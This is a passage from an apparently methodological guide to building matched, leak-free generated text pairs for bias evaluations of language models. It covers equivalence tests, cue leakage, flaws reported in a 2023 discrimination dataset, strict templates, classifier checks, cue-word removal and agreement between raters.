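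Generated text makes one part of Cutler's problem easier and another harder. An evaluator can request another version of a failed item, whereas a psycholinguist has to choose from the words a language already has. But word frequencies are available in published tables, and a newly generated medical question has no existing rating for anxiety. A text also has more attributes than a word. If each of ten off-target attributes independently rules out a tenth of the pairs, about 35 percent remain, and with twenty attributes about 12 percent do.

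Evaluators also need enough pairs for a reason that has nothing to do with matching. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark argued that psychologists were testing whether their results would hold for new people but not whether they would hold for new words. They treated the words they happened to have used as if there were no others. In model evaluation, repeated runs take the place of people, and the same mistake is easy to make. For an average effect measured on matched pairs,

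variance = σₚ² / n + σᵣ² / (n × r)

Here n is the number of pairs and r the number of runs per pair. σₚ is how much the true effect varies from pair to pair, and σᵣ how much the measured difference varies from run to run. Extra runs shrink only the last term. With 10 pairs and a thousand runs of each, the evaluator knows the effect for those 10 pairs almost exactly, but any claim about medical questions in general still rests on a sample of 10.

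### Why a non-significant difference isn't a match

After norming, many researchers run an ordinary significance test on each off-target attribute and call the conditions matched if p is above 0.05. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, looked for this habit in *Brain & Language*. Of the 86 articles they found that reported properties of the items or participants that are known exactly, such as word length, 58 ran significance tests on those properties, and 47 of the 58 took a non-significant result to mean that the groups were equal. Politzer-Ahles and Chen, in *You don't need t- or F-tests to show that your groups are matched*, found that 48 percent of 63 articles from another journal used tests to judge matching.

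Failing to find a difference with an ordinary test doesn't show that there is none, and often there are too few items to detect one. Politzer-Ahles and Chen demonstrated the consequences with simulated data on how fast people recognise nouns and verbs. They made reaction time depend partly on word length (a correlation of 0.35) and not at all on part of speech, then grouped the words so that the nouns were slightly, but not significantly, longer. The nouns still came out slower. A researcher following the usual routine would have ruled out length and concluded that people process nouns and verbs differently. When they included length in a regression, the difference between nouns and verbs was no longer significant.

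In an equivalence test, the evaluator has to show that a difference is small. They choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and run two one-sided tests of the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large, one for each direction. If they can reject both hypotheses at the 5 percent level, the difference counts as negligible. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends fixing the margin in advance, because researchers can tune a margin chosen later to fit the result.

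An invented example shows how the two kinds of test can disagree. Raters score how anxious the patient sounds in each text of 60 matched pairs, on a seven-point scale. The women's versions score 0.15 points higher on average, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9, and the evaluator has set a margin of 0.3. The standard error is 0.9/√60, or about 0.116, so the ordinary test gives

t = 0.15 / 0.116 ≈ 1.29

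The p-value is about 0.20, and by the usual routine the pairs are matched. But the 90 percent interval is

0.15 ± 1.67 × 0.116, or about −0.04 to 0.34

The upper end lies outside the margin, so the evaluator has not shown equivalence. Because 0.15 is halfway between zero and the margin, these ratings are as compatible with a leak of 0.3 points as with no leak.

About 100 pairs would bring the upper end of the interval just under 0.3 if the average and the spread stayed the same, but either could change. If the true difference is 0.15, a new set of 100 pairs will average more than that about half the time and fail. For an 80 percent chance of passing at that true difference, the evaluator would need about 225 pairs. Items with no true difference need fewer pairs, but with 60 pairs they would still pass only about 64 percent of the time.

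Large samples produce the opposite disagreement. With 2,000 pairs, the same spread and an average difference of 0.05, the ordinary test is significant (t is about 2.5). But the 90 percent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.08, well inside the margin. An evaluator who relied on the ordinary test would reject a usable set.

### A test that no result could have passed

*Generating Experimental Text Stimuli for Psychological Research Using ChatGPT*, by Jacqueline Lechuga and Nakul Karle (*Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*), is one of the few published studies to apply equivalence tests to model-written materials. Lechuga and Karle had GPT-4 imitate materials that a researcher had written. Students rated both versions, and sample size determined the outcome.

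In one study, 60 students read online dating profiles that revealed either a lot or a little about their owner, and rated how close they expected to feel to that person. The GPT-4 profiles passed the manipulation check, with average ratings of 3.75 for high disclosure and 2.38 for low. The gap was larger for the human-written profiles, which averaged 4.62 and 2.68. In the other study, 67 students rated sentences that implied a trait, such as laziness, without naming it. They rated the GPT-4 sentences for negative traits as less negative than the human-written ones.

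For positive traits, the two sets of sentences received the same average rating, 6.23, but the equivalence test was inconclusive because the sample was too small to establish equivalence within the chosen margin. Lechuga and Karle set that margin at 0.15 standard deviations. With 67 participants, even a difference of exactly zero, the most favourable result possible, gives a t-value of only 0.15 × √67, or about 1.23. The usual 5 percent threshold requires about 1.67, and theirs was stricter because they corrected for running several tests. They would have needed more than 120 participants at the 5 percent threshold and more than 220 at their own.

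Clark's argument also applies to the dating profiles. Each student read four profiles, one for each combination of author and level of disclosure, so the finding that the human-written profiles worked better rests on one pair of texts from each author, however many students took part. The two GPT-4 profiles may also differ in more than disclosure, because after requesting the reserved one, Lechuga and Karle asked for answers "less expressive of personality and interests". A reader might feel distant from that person because they seem dull rather than because they disclose little.

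### Are the items a sample?

Sassenhagen and Alday have a deeper objection to testing items, which would also apply to equivalence tests. Researchers use significance tests to draw conclusions about a population from a random sample, but here they want to know about the words in the experiment, not all the words they could have used. If the nouns in a study are on average 0.6 letters longer than the verbs, that difference is known exactly, so there is no uncertainty for a test to resolve. Sassenhagen and Alday recommend that researchers report the means and standardised differences, match the items as well as they reasonably can, and include the remaining differences in the analysis.

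They are right about a word count on a finished set of items, where the evaluator can compare the average difference with the margin directly. Ratings are different, because another group of raters would give somewhat different numbers. The process that generated the items can also produce more of them. Politzer-Ahles and Chen allow that a test can be useful for judging a matching procedure, as opposed to one matched sample, and a generator with its instructions is such a procedure. An evaluator who takes Clark seriously wants to say something about texts beyond these 60 pairs, so the generator's average leak matters as well as the leak in this batch. It makes sense to report both the plain difference and the interval.

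Neither figure guarantees that any particular pair differs only in the intended attribute. With the numbers in the invented example and a roughly bell-shaped spread, about three quarters of the pairs differ in anxiety by more than 0.3 points in one direction or the other, although some of that is noise in the ratings. Differences in opposite directions may largely cancel out in an average effect, but not in a count of how often the model changes its advice.

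### A procedure for generated items

Before the generator writes anything, the evaluator lists the off-target attributes. For the clinical question about chest tightness, these would include the medical facts (symptoms, severity and onset), how anxious and how certain the patient sounds, and the length and reading level of the text. Anything a doctor would consider belongs on the list, as does anything the generator is known to change.

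Each attribute on the list needs a margin. Lechuga and Karle took theirs from the average small effect in social psychology, a convention that doesn't indicate how much leakage an evaluation can tolerate. It is better to base the margin on how much a leak could change the evaluation's result. Suppose a pilot with separate items suggests that each extra point of rated anxiety makes the model 4 percentage points more likely to advise an overnight stay. A leak of 0.3 points would then account for about 1.2 percentage points, which is tolerable if the evaluator is looking for a gender difference of 10 points but too large if they are looking for one of 2.

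Constraining the generator should reduce the number of failures, but the evaluator still has to measure the finished texts. Qian, Patten and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Neurolinguistic Stimuli using LLM Prompting*, built a tool that had GPT-4o write pairs of vignettes, one relevant to the reader and one not, while controlling linguistic variables to keep each pair parallel.

Programs can count words and compute reading levels. For the other attributes, human raters or an LLM judge should see one text at a time, in random order, without the condition label and preferably without ever seeing its partner. This is only partly blind, because nobody can hide from a rater that the patient in the text is a woman, and some raters may hear more anxiety in the same words when a woman says them. For off-target ratings, the evaluator can neutralise "woman" and "she" in a copy of the text. (Later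 sections cover tests that remove cue words, and what to do when raters disagree.)

The evaluator next tests whether the target attribute changed. For gender, the change is sufficient if nearly all raters identify the patient's gender correctly. For a graded attribute such as pushiness, statistical significance is too weak a standard, because with enough pairs even a barely pushier rewrite will reach it. The evaluator can set a minimum difference in advance, say one point on the seven-point scale, and require the whole confidence interval to lie above it.

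The evaluator then runs an equivalence test on every off-target attribute. If the evaluator accepts the set only when all of them pass, the number of tests needs no correction, because a leaky set would be accepted only if every leaky attribute passed by mistake, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent for any one of them. This rule requires a larger sample, however. With 60 pairs and the spread and margin of the invented example, ten clean and unrelated attributes would all pass only about 1 percent of the time. About 145 pairs would raise this to roughly 80 percent.

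The evaluator can rewrite or drop pairs that fail, but then has to check the revised set with new ratings. Rewriting can change other attributes, since a text rewritten to sound calmer may also become shorter. Dropping pairs can make the set look better than it is, because some pairs look bad only because the ratings are noisy. If noise accounts for half the variance in the rated differences, removing the worst pairs lowers the true average difference by only half as much as the rated average. When the rated average falls from 0.15 to 0.05, the true average may have fallen only to 0.10, and the evaluator can't detect this from the old ratings. Dropping pairs can also narrow the set, for instance if most of the failures are about one kind of symptom, so the evaluator should report what they removed.

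Small differences usually remain, and Sassenhagen and Alday recommend putting them into the analysis. For matched pairs this can be a simple regression:

ΔYᵢ = τ + β × Δxᵢ + error

ΔY is the change in the model's answer for pair i, Δx is the difference in rated anxiety, and τ is the estimated effect for a pair with no difference in anxiety. If raters measure anxiety imperfectly, the adjustment leaves some of its effect in τ. Matching has the same limitation, as Politzer-Ahles and Chen point out, because researchers can only match on what they have measured.

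They also suggest a fallback for researchers who predict the direction of an effect: let the leak work against the prediction. If anxious patients are more likely to get an overnight stay and the women's texts sound more anxious, anxiety can't explain a finding that the model sends women home more often. This requires confidence about which way anxiety pushes the answer, which may be hard to know for a language model without a pilot.

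### Choosing items after seeing the answers

All of this has to happen before the tested model answers the questions. Liben-Nowell and colleagues show how much can go wrong if it doesn't, using 1,081 spoken words that listeners had tried to identify through background noise. Earlier studies had reported that a word is harder to recognise if the words that sound like it also sound like one another. Those studies compared a set of words high on this property with a set low on it, and matched the two sets on other attributes.

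Liben-Nowell and colleagues had a program use the listeners' accuracy scores to choose the sets. From the same pool, it could assemble 50-word sets, closely matched on frequency and number of similar-sounding words, that showed a strong effect in either the reported direction or the opposite one. When the program chose 5,000 pairs of matched sets without using the scores, only 105 gave a significant result, 41 in one direction and 64 in the other. The full set of words showed no effect. Good matching therefore doesn't prevent a spurious effect if the person choosing the items knows the outcomes.

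A milder version of this is tempting. When the model gives very different advice within some pairs, the evaluator rereads those pairs, finds that a few of the women sound anxious, and removes the flawed pairs. The evaluator doesn't reread the pairs where the advice stayed the same, although just as many of those may be flawed. Each removal is defensible, but together they shrink the estimate towards zero. Rereading only the pairs that contradicted the hypothesis would push the estimate away from zero. If someone finds a flaw after the model has answered, a person who can't see the answers should apply the same rule to every pair, and the evaluator should report the result with and without the exclusions.

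### What published studies have measured

Wang, Hu and Zhao ran an early off-target check on model-written edits. In *Beyond Agreement* (2024), they studied what affects the scores that programs give to essays by learners of English. They had GPT-4 Turbo correct the errors in an essay, make its language more complex or simplify it. For each kind of edit they compared the original and rewritten essays on seven measures: the number of words, the number of sentences, sentence length, grammatical depth, the variety and rarity of the vocabulary, and the density of errors. They expressed each change as a standardised difference,

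D = (mean of rewritten essays − mean of originals) / pooled standard deviation

Correcting errors greatly reduced their density and left vocabulary and sentence structure almost unchanged. Making the language more complex increased the variety and rarity of the words and, to a lesser extent, the grammatical complexity, with little effect on length or errors. Evaluators want this pattern, and reporting it for every measure is more informative than giving a single verdict.

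D can be small even when the rewriter consistently changes an attribute it was meant to leave alone, because D divides by the pooled standard deviation, which is large when essays differ a lot from one another. If essay length has a standard deviation of 100 words and the rewriter adds 15 words to every essay, D is 0.15, yet every pair differs in the same direction. For matched pairs, the evaluator should also look at the differences within pairs.

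Wang and colleagues checked the content by comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. Similarity to the original averaged about 0.94 after error correction, 0.82 to 0.85 after simplification and 0.75 to 0.76 after the language became more complex. They conclude that the edits kept most of the meaning. The figures are hard to interpret without knowing what a harmless paraphrase would score, and a single similarity score can't separate the intended change from unintended ones. In one printed example, an essay about opening a shop, the simplified version changes "high branded shoes" to popular ones and learning to invest money to learning to use it well, which a grader who cares about content might notice.

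Rating scales can cover attributes that word counts miss. In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, Matera (2025) studied calls in which executives present company results to investors and analysts. A language model scored each call from 0 to 10 on six dimensions: guidance about the future, jargon, confidence, global perspective, sentiment and uncertainty. Matera then had a language model rewrite the executives' remarks along one dimension at a time while keeping the numbers fixed. A statistical model trained on past calls was used to predict how analysts' earnings forecasts would respond.

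Keeping the numbers fixed rules out one important leak, and a program can check that they haven't changed. Leaks between the six dimensions are harder to rule out, because an executive who sounds more uncertain usually also sounds less confident and less optimistic. Matera's conclusion that analysts overreact to optimism and underreact to uncertainty requires rewrites that change one without changing the other. A six-by-six table could show the scores, with a row for each kind of rewrite and a column for the change in each score. In a clean set, the large changes would all lie on the diagonal. Some change off the diagonal may follow from the meaning of the words, since it is difficult to imagine a text that is more uncertain but exactly as confident. The evaluator would therefore have to decide how much of it is acceptable.

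An LLM judge can also screen edits one by one. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds odd behaviour in a model's responses and has an AI agent edit the prompt to discover the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

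The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would or would not change the behaviour, and filtered the claims in three ways. One LLM judge kept only those with a concrete explanation. Another compared the original and edited prompts, without knowing what effect the edit had, and flagged edits that changed more than one thing, some deliberately and others by accident in long prompts. To test reproducibility, an agent redid each edit from a description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and checked whether the result was the same. The table gives the number of claims left after each stage. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and Petri is a tool that generates test conversations automatically.

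| Tested model and prompts | All claims | Concrete, balanced | Reproducible | Not confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, WildChat | 4,433 | 1,637 | 1,433 | 1,294 |
| Qwen3 8B, WildChat | 4,041 | 1,870 | 1,666 | 1,497 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, WildChat | 3,972 | 1,309 | 1,173 | 1,076 |
| Qwen3 8B, Petri | 2,125 | 1,442 | 1,277 | 1,196 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, Petri | 1,322 | 708 | 630 | 580 |

The numbers drop steeply in the second column partly because the researchers also balanced true and false claims at that stage and capped the total. After that, the reproducibility filter removed 10 to 12 percent of the claims in each row and the confound filter another 6 to 10 percent. Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test whether tools for reading a model's internal activity help predict its behaviour, and found that they didn't, with or without the filters.

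Hiding the outcome from the judge that describes the edits is good practice and easy to copy. The reproducibility filter also provides a practical test of whether an edit's wording matters, since the agent rarely makes the change in the same words. However, the filter selects claims by their results, which suits a set of prediction questions but would bias an estimate of how often such edits change a model's behaviour. A reproducible effect also doesn't have to come from the intended attribute, since different rewriters may all introduce the same unintended change.

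## How unintended cues leak into generated items

Leakage is an unintended difference between conditions that the tested model could respond to, such as a worried tone in the woman's version of a medical question or a typo in the man's. How much harm it does depends mainly on whether the difference is correlated with the condition across items.

Suppose a typo makes a model 4 percentage points less likely to approve a loan, and the generator puts a typo in 20 percent of the men's applications and 20 percent of the women's. The typos make the results noisier but favour neither group, and the noise shrinks as the evaluator adds applications. If the generator instead puts a typo in 30 percent of the women's applications and 10 percent of the men's, the typos alone lower the women's approval rate by 0.8 points relative to the men's, and adding applications doesn't reduce this bias.

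### Habits of the generator

Language models tend to make certain changes regardless of the instruction. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve argumentative texts and compared the results with the originals on 57 measures. The models shortened student essays by roughly 5 to 37 percent but lengthened a set of very short arguments by about 40 percent. They also chose longer words, merged sentences and, in English, made the tone more negative. Length and tone are therefore worth checking in any rewritten set, although most of these models were small and are now old, and models make more changes when asked to improve a text than when asked to alter one attribute.

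A rewriting model's habitual changes do the most damage when only one text in each pair has been rewritten. If the evaluator keeps a man's question as a person wrote it and has a model turn it into a woman's, all of these changes coincide with the change in gender. Double rewriting (covered in a later section) puts both texts through the model, which removes differences caused by habits that affect both texts equally. It doesn't remove differences caused by habits that depend on the attribute.

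Evaluative words are harder to spot than changes in length. If the generator calls one loan applicant a "nurse" and the other a "dedicated nurse", the descriptions differ by only one word. Models also invent details. Matera, who had a model rewrite company earnings calls, warns that the output can contain references to unrelated firms and stray figures even when the instructions are careful. Matera used an LLM judge to flag these, but the judge was another copy of the model that wrote the text, so it may have missed some of the problems for the same reasons the writer introduced them. In an exam question, an added detail can reveal the answer, as a later section shows.

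Some leaks come from the way a set of items is put together. A generator that fills in every combination of attributes will describe some people who couldn't exist, and it may leave traces of its instructions in the text, such as an unfilled slot. A widely known dataset from 2023 has both problems and several others.

### A discrimination dataset written by a model

Alex Tamkin and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built the dataset to test whether language models discriminate when they make decisions about people. A language model wrote 70 scenarios in which someone applies for a scholarship, say, or needs a kidney transplant, each ending with a yes-or-no question. The model then filled in every combination of three genders, five racial groups and nine ages from 20 to 100:

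70 × 3 × 5 × 9 = 9,450 texts

A second set suggested these attributes through names. "Yes" was meant to be the good outcome for the person in every scenario, and the researchers asked human raters for feedback to check this. An evaluator can measure discrimination as the difference in a model's tendency to answer "yes" for different groups. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 favoured some groups and disfavoured others in certain settings, and that carefully worded instructions significantly reduced both kinds of discrimination.

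This design requires the 135 versions of a scenario to match in everything but the stated attributes. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, checked this by sorting the texts into 1,890 groups of five meant to differ only in the person's race. They deleted the race term, corrected "a" and "an" where necessary, and compared the remaining text. The five texts still differed in 1,729 groups (91.48 percent). The same procedure for age gave 1,050 groups of nine, and the texts differed in more than age in 1,034 of them (98.48 percent).

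A group of nine texts has more chances of a mismatch than a group of five, so the higher figure for age doesn't mean that age leaked more. If each text independently had a 38 percent chance of departing from a shared wording, about 91 percent of groups of five and 99 percent of groups of nine would contain a mismatch. Both reported figures also count a stray letter the same as a changed description.

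Some of the changed descriptions bear directly on the decision, as in a scenario about a person who wants to join the military. Among the 60-year-olds, the generator described the Black woman, the Hispanic woman and the white non-binary person as "young", the white woman and the Black man as "elderly", and the white and Hispanic men as "old". Among the 30-year-old men, it described the Black, Asian and Hispanic recruits as "young" and the white and Native American recruits as "not young". If a model favored the 30-year-old Black man over the white man, the cause could be race or the difference between "young" and "not young".

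Mechanical errors also varied with gender. By Claude 4.5 Sonnet's count, the person's pronouns switched partway through (from "she" to "their", for example) in 24.7 percent of the female versions and 22.3 percent of the male ones, but in only 0.3 percent of the non-binary ones. The generator presumably started from a text with "they" and missed some replacements. These errors add mostly noise to a comparison of women with men, but they bias a comparison of either group with non-binary people. An unresolved "a(n)", as in "a(n) 40-year-old", remained in 27 percent of male, 33 percent of female and 47 percent of non-binary versions.

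Christian and Mazor also found 1,386 spelling errors, sometimes spread very unevenly within a scenario. In one about a documentary award, the text for a 30-year-old white man had no typos, while the text for a Native American woman of the same age had five.

Filling in every age produced a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher who had insured a home for many years and a 100-year-old military recruit with "great potential". United States law bars people from enlisting at 100, so a model's rejection of the recruit is little evidence of prejudice.

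The human raters could not have caught most of these cues. They saw only 29 of the 70 scenarios, and a rater who reads only one version of a scenario can't notice that another version describes the same age differently. Two scenarios fail even the basic requirement that "yes" be the favorable answer for the person. One of them asks whether to suspend a person's account permanently.

All of these findings concern the texts. They don't reveal how much the errors changed Claude's answers, and some of the errors may have cancelled out. (A later section covers a reanalysis of the dataset on Llama models.)

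### Strict templates

Christian and Mazor discarded five scenarios and turned the other 65 into strict templates. Each scenario has one master text with slots for race, gender, pronouns and the matching verb forms. Few teams could read 9,450 texts closely, but Christian and Mazor estimate that one researcher can check 70 templates in less than two hours.

They kept two genders and four racial groups, which gave 520 texts. They dropped age because they couldn't separate unfair treatment from treatment that was reasonable or legally required. They also made a version of each scenario that specified no race or gender and used "they" as the pronoun.

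Christian and Mazor found that race and gender changed the answers of both models they tested, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured each answer as the log odds of "yes" against "no" and predicted it from the model's answer to the version without race or gender. Adding race and gender as predictors significantly improved the prediction for both models (p < 0.001). Both models favoured Black people, and Qwen also favoured women.

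For these two models, demographic differences don't depend on the errors in the original texts. We still don't know how much those errors contributed to the 2023 findings, because Christian and Mazor tested different models and left out age.

They also report how far answers moved, in either direction, when the text included race and gender. The average shift in log odds was 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. A shift of 1.34 turns an even chance of "yes" into about 79 percent. These averages may overstate the influence of race and gender, because the version without them is also shorter and uses a different pronoun, and any rewording can shift an answer somewhat.

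Results on the new items also qualify the earlier finding about instructions. Telling the models to ignore race and gender, or not to discriminate, only partly reduced the differences between groups, and the preference for Black people remained. Individual answers also moved further from those the models gave without demographic information. For Qwen, the average distance rose from 1.34 to about 2.5 with either instruction.

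### Artefacts of the template

A strict template can guarantee that two texts differ only in the words "Black" and "white", but not that both words sound equally natural there. American writers often mention that a person is Black but usually don't mention that a person is white. Linguists use the term markedness for this habit of labeling only the case that departs from an assumed default.

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, argue that markedness can produce misleading bias scores. They filled three sets of templates with six racial terms and had language models, the newest of which were Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. They calculated how often each model mislabelled positive or neutral sentences about each group as negative, compared with the average for all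 groups. On one of the three sets, most models made this mistake significantly more often for sentences about white people. Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that this happens because phrases such as "White president" are rare in the models' training text, and they doubt that the models are prejudiced against white people.

They present this as a hypothesis, and some of their results don't fit it well. Several models showed a similar pattern for African Americans, whose race writers often state. Some templates also read oddly with any racial term. One, for example, defines "a Black cartoonist" or "a white cartoonist" as a person who draws cartoons. Newer models may be less affected. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of this error, averaged over the three sets, was 0.207 for Llama 2 13B and 0.020 for Llama 3 8B.

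The objection also applies to Christian and Mazor's templates, which state that a person is white. That unusual word could explain part of the models' preference for Black applicants. Comparing the Black applicant with one whose race is unstated avoids the word, but a model may treat the second applicant as white, as two of the three models did in the study of demographic cues described earlier.

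Templates can also be brittle. *Bias Beyond English* (2023) cites work by Seshadri and colleagues that found many ways bias templates can fail, and recommends testing several paraphrases of each template. Kohankhaki and colleagues would rather use real texts whose authors or subjects belong to a known group than insert labels. This removes the unnatural phrasing but gives up the matched pairs, so the texts again differ in topic and style.

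Where a word or pronoun can convey the attribute, filling templates by program seems clearly better than having a model write every version. The problems Kohankhaki and colleagues describe affect every text that contains the label, so an evaluator can look for them by changing the label or the template. The errors in the 2023 dataset differ from text to text, which makes them much harder to find. A language model can still write the master texts, as it did for Christian and Mazor's scenarios, and paraphrase them. For tone or dialect, evaluators still need generated versions and ways to detect leaks in them.

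### Guessing the condition from what remains

Deleting the race term and comparing the remaining text worked for the 2023 dataset because that text should have been identical across conditions. This method doesn't work for an angry complaint and a calm one, because deleting a term wouldn't leave text that should match. The evaluator can instead train a classifier to predict the condition from features meant to be neutral, such as length and punctuation, or from the text with the known cue words blanked out. If the classifier beats chance on texts it wasn't trained on, the conditions differ in something besides the cue.

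The unfinished "a(n)" shows what the accuracy means. If a feature appears in a share p₁ of one condition and p₀ of the other, and the conditions are equally large, a classifier that uses only this feature can reach

accuracy = 0.5 + |p₁ − p₀| / 2

When a cue appears in 47 percent of texts about non-binary people and 27 percent of texts about men, a guess based on that cue alone is right 60 percent of the time, given equal numbers of texts about each group. For women and men, the figure is only 53 percent, which an evaluator with a few hundred texts could easily mistake for chance.

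The classifier test comes from research on natural language inference, in which a program decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal the answer, so a classifier that never sees the premise should be right about a third of the time. In human-written data such classifiers often do better, partly because of what *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) calls "give-away" words. For example, people asked to contradict a description of an activity often wrote that the person was sleeping.

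Labels are even easier to guess from model-written hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions that human workers had followed for a well-known dataset. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses was right 86 to 96 percent of the time on the models' versions and 72 percent on the human one. A simpler classifier using only ten words passed 60 percent on each model's hypotheses but barely beat the baseline on the human ones.

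The cause was largely repetition. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training examples, typically to contradict the premise. Two of Llama's give-away words, "Someone" and "catch", had appeared in an example in the instructions. These are older models, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the output unfiltered, but wording from the instructions an evaluator writes for each condition can end up in the items in the same way.

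To find such words, they calculated

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

An evaluator with two conditions of equal size can do the same, using the condition in place of the label. A word unrelated to the condition should score about 0.5, so frequent words that score near 0 or 1 are worth reading in context.

Both texts of a matched pair should go into the same set, whether training or test. If the classifier is trained on the man's version of a scenario and tested on the woman's, it may associate the scenario with the label "man" and predict that label again, which lowers its accuracy and can hide a leak. Chance accuracy doesn't prove that the items have no leak, because a better classifier, or the model being evaluated, might detect a difference that this classifier missed. High accuracy shows that a difference exists, but not that it changes the evaluated model's answers.

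### Removing the cue words

An evaluator can check whether particular words cause an effect by removing them and repeating the test. Bao and Srikumar (2026) did this in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, a study of temporal illusions, in which periods of equal length seem to differ. In the oddball effect, for example, an unexpected item in a uniform series seems to last longer than the others. They turned five such illusions into pairs of short stories and asked 60 people and 14 language models which of two equally long events felt longer, either to the character or to the reader. The models showed every effect that people did, on average more strongly.

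A model might get these results by matching words instead of judging the situation. If one story has a form with fainter ink "than usual" and the other describes its forms as "consistent", the wording may indicate which answer psychologists would expect.

Bao and Srikumar first tried to account for unintended differences between paired stories statistically. They scored both stories in each of 250 hand-edited pairs on 15 measures in 10 groups: length, word frequency, concreteness, sentiment, affect, predictability, overlap with the question, words about time, cue words and sentence structure. They then used the differences in a regression predicting which story a model would choose. Controlling for all 15 measures changed the proportion of expected choices by at most 0.06. Only cue words had a notable effect, with models tending to choose the story that had more of them. The effect in people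 was in the same direction and similar in size, but not reliable.

Next, Gemma 3 27B rewrote every pair twice. One rewrite removed the cue words from both stories but kept the characters, the events and their order. The other was an ordinary paraphrase, which showed how much any rewording would change the answers. A program checked the cue-neutralised pairs for listed cue words and similar length, and had the model retry any that failed. Bao and Srikumar left out the 25 of 250 pairs that never passed. One of the researchers also checked the rewritten pairs by hand and judged that 95 percent preserved the original events and order.

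Three of the five illusions (the oddball effect, emotional time dilation and the effect of temporal order) stayed about as strong without the cue words. The familiarity effect, in which a routine task seems shorter than a new one, weakened but remained well above chance.

The filled-duration effect, which compares a busy period with an empty one, changed the most. The models' preference for the empty period fell towards chance when the question was about the character. When it was about the reader, they chose the busy period even more often than before, as the psychological literature predicts. The paraphrased pairs mostly gave results close to the originals, so the changes came from the cue words rather than the rewording.

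An effect that remains in this test can't come only from matching the removed words. A weaker effect is harder to interpret, as Bao and Srikumar point out, because for some illusions the cue words are part of the manipulation. A story about an unfamiliar task, for example, has to convey that the task is unfamiliar. Their printed example has the opposite problem, because the neutralised version drops "than usual" but still describes the ink on one form as "lighter", a comparison that marks the form as different. Whether "lighter" is a leftover cue or the event in the story is a matter of judgement.

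The 25 missing pairs also limit the result. They may be the pairs in which the cue words were hardest to separate from the events, and so where removing those words would have mattered most. Filtering had a larger effect on the full benchmark of 6,684 pairs. To limit changes in length, Bao and Srikumar discarded a pair if every paraphrased story differed from its source by more than seven words. They estimate that this kept about 95 percent of the short pairs but only 39 percent of the long ones.

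Edits meant to remove a feature can also introduce other differences. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, has a language model delete a suspected feature in an edit meant to leave the correct label unchanged. A reviewer examined 100 of these edits that an LLM judge had accepted. The feature was gone in 98, but the correct label had changed in 6. Five of those 6 were among the 50 inference examples, where small changes in wording can decide whether one sentence follows from another. Only one reviewer checked the edits, so the rate of agreement between reviewers is unknown.

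## When raters disagree about whether a pair is clean

Careful readers can disagree about whether a pair is clean, meaning that its two texts differ only in the target attribute. In the invented rewrite of the clinical question, the man's nausea became "some nausea" when the patient became a woman. A doctor might read that as a milder symptom, while a reader without medical training might not notice the change. The evaluator has to decide whose reading to measure and what to do when readings differ.

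### Choosing the raters

If the attribute is something that words convey to people in general, such as anger or deference, ordinary readers should rate it. A study can hardly draw conclusions about pushy requests if most people don't find them pushy. *BLiMP* (2019), a test of whether language models prefer acceptable English sentences to unacceptable ones, had twenty native speakers judge each of 335 program-generated pairs. Individual speakers chose the intended sentence 88.6 percent of the time, and the majority chose it for 96.4 percent of the pairs. If the individual errors had all been random, a majority of twenty would almost never have been wrong, so most speakers probably read the dozen or so pairs without a majority for the intended sentence differently from the researchers.

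Pairs that involve technical attributes need expert raters. For example, only someone with medical training can judge whether two descriptions of chest tightness call for the same care. But experts also disagree. *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals* reviews studies in which professionals interpreted recordings of a baby's heart rate during labour differently. Experts may also be poor judges of how a text sounds to other people, and they are expensive, so they usually check only a sample.

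An LLM judge can rate every pair on every attribute at little cost. But its ratings substitute for human ratings, so the evaluator needs evidence that the two agree.

The reason to ask the tested model itself is that leakage is defined as a difference this model could respond to. If the model infers that the woman is more anxious, anxiety could explain its advice even though no human reader notices any. Its answers also show whether the cue worked. If it never infers that the patient is a woman, identical advice is weak evidence that it treats women and men alike. But models can respond to features they don't report. Dialect changed OLMo's answers even though it never classified the writers as Black.

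Evaluators can usually afford both human ratings and the model's own inferences, and should use them for different purposes. Human ratings should settle how to describe the difference between two texts, because people who read the results will take a word like "pushier" in its ordinary sense. The model's inferences help to explain its answers. If people hear equal anxiety in both texts and the model doesn't, either people missed a difference in wording or the model is applying a stereotype. (A test described below can help to separate these.)

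### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. They both call 80 clean and 4 flawed, and they split on the other 16, with each rater calling 8 of those flawed. Their percentage agreement, the share of pairs on which they give the same verdict, is 84 percent. But each rater calls 88 percent of all pairs clean, so two people who gave out verdicts at random in those proportions would also agree most of the time:

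pₑ = 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.789

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with this expected agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.24

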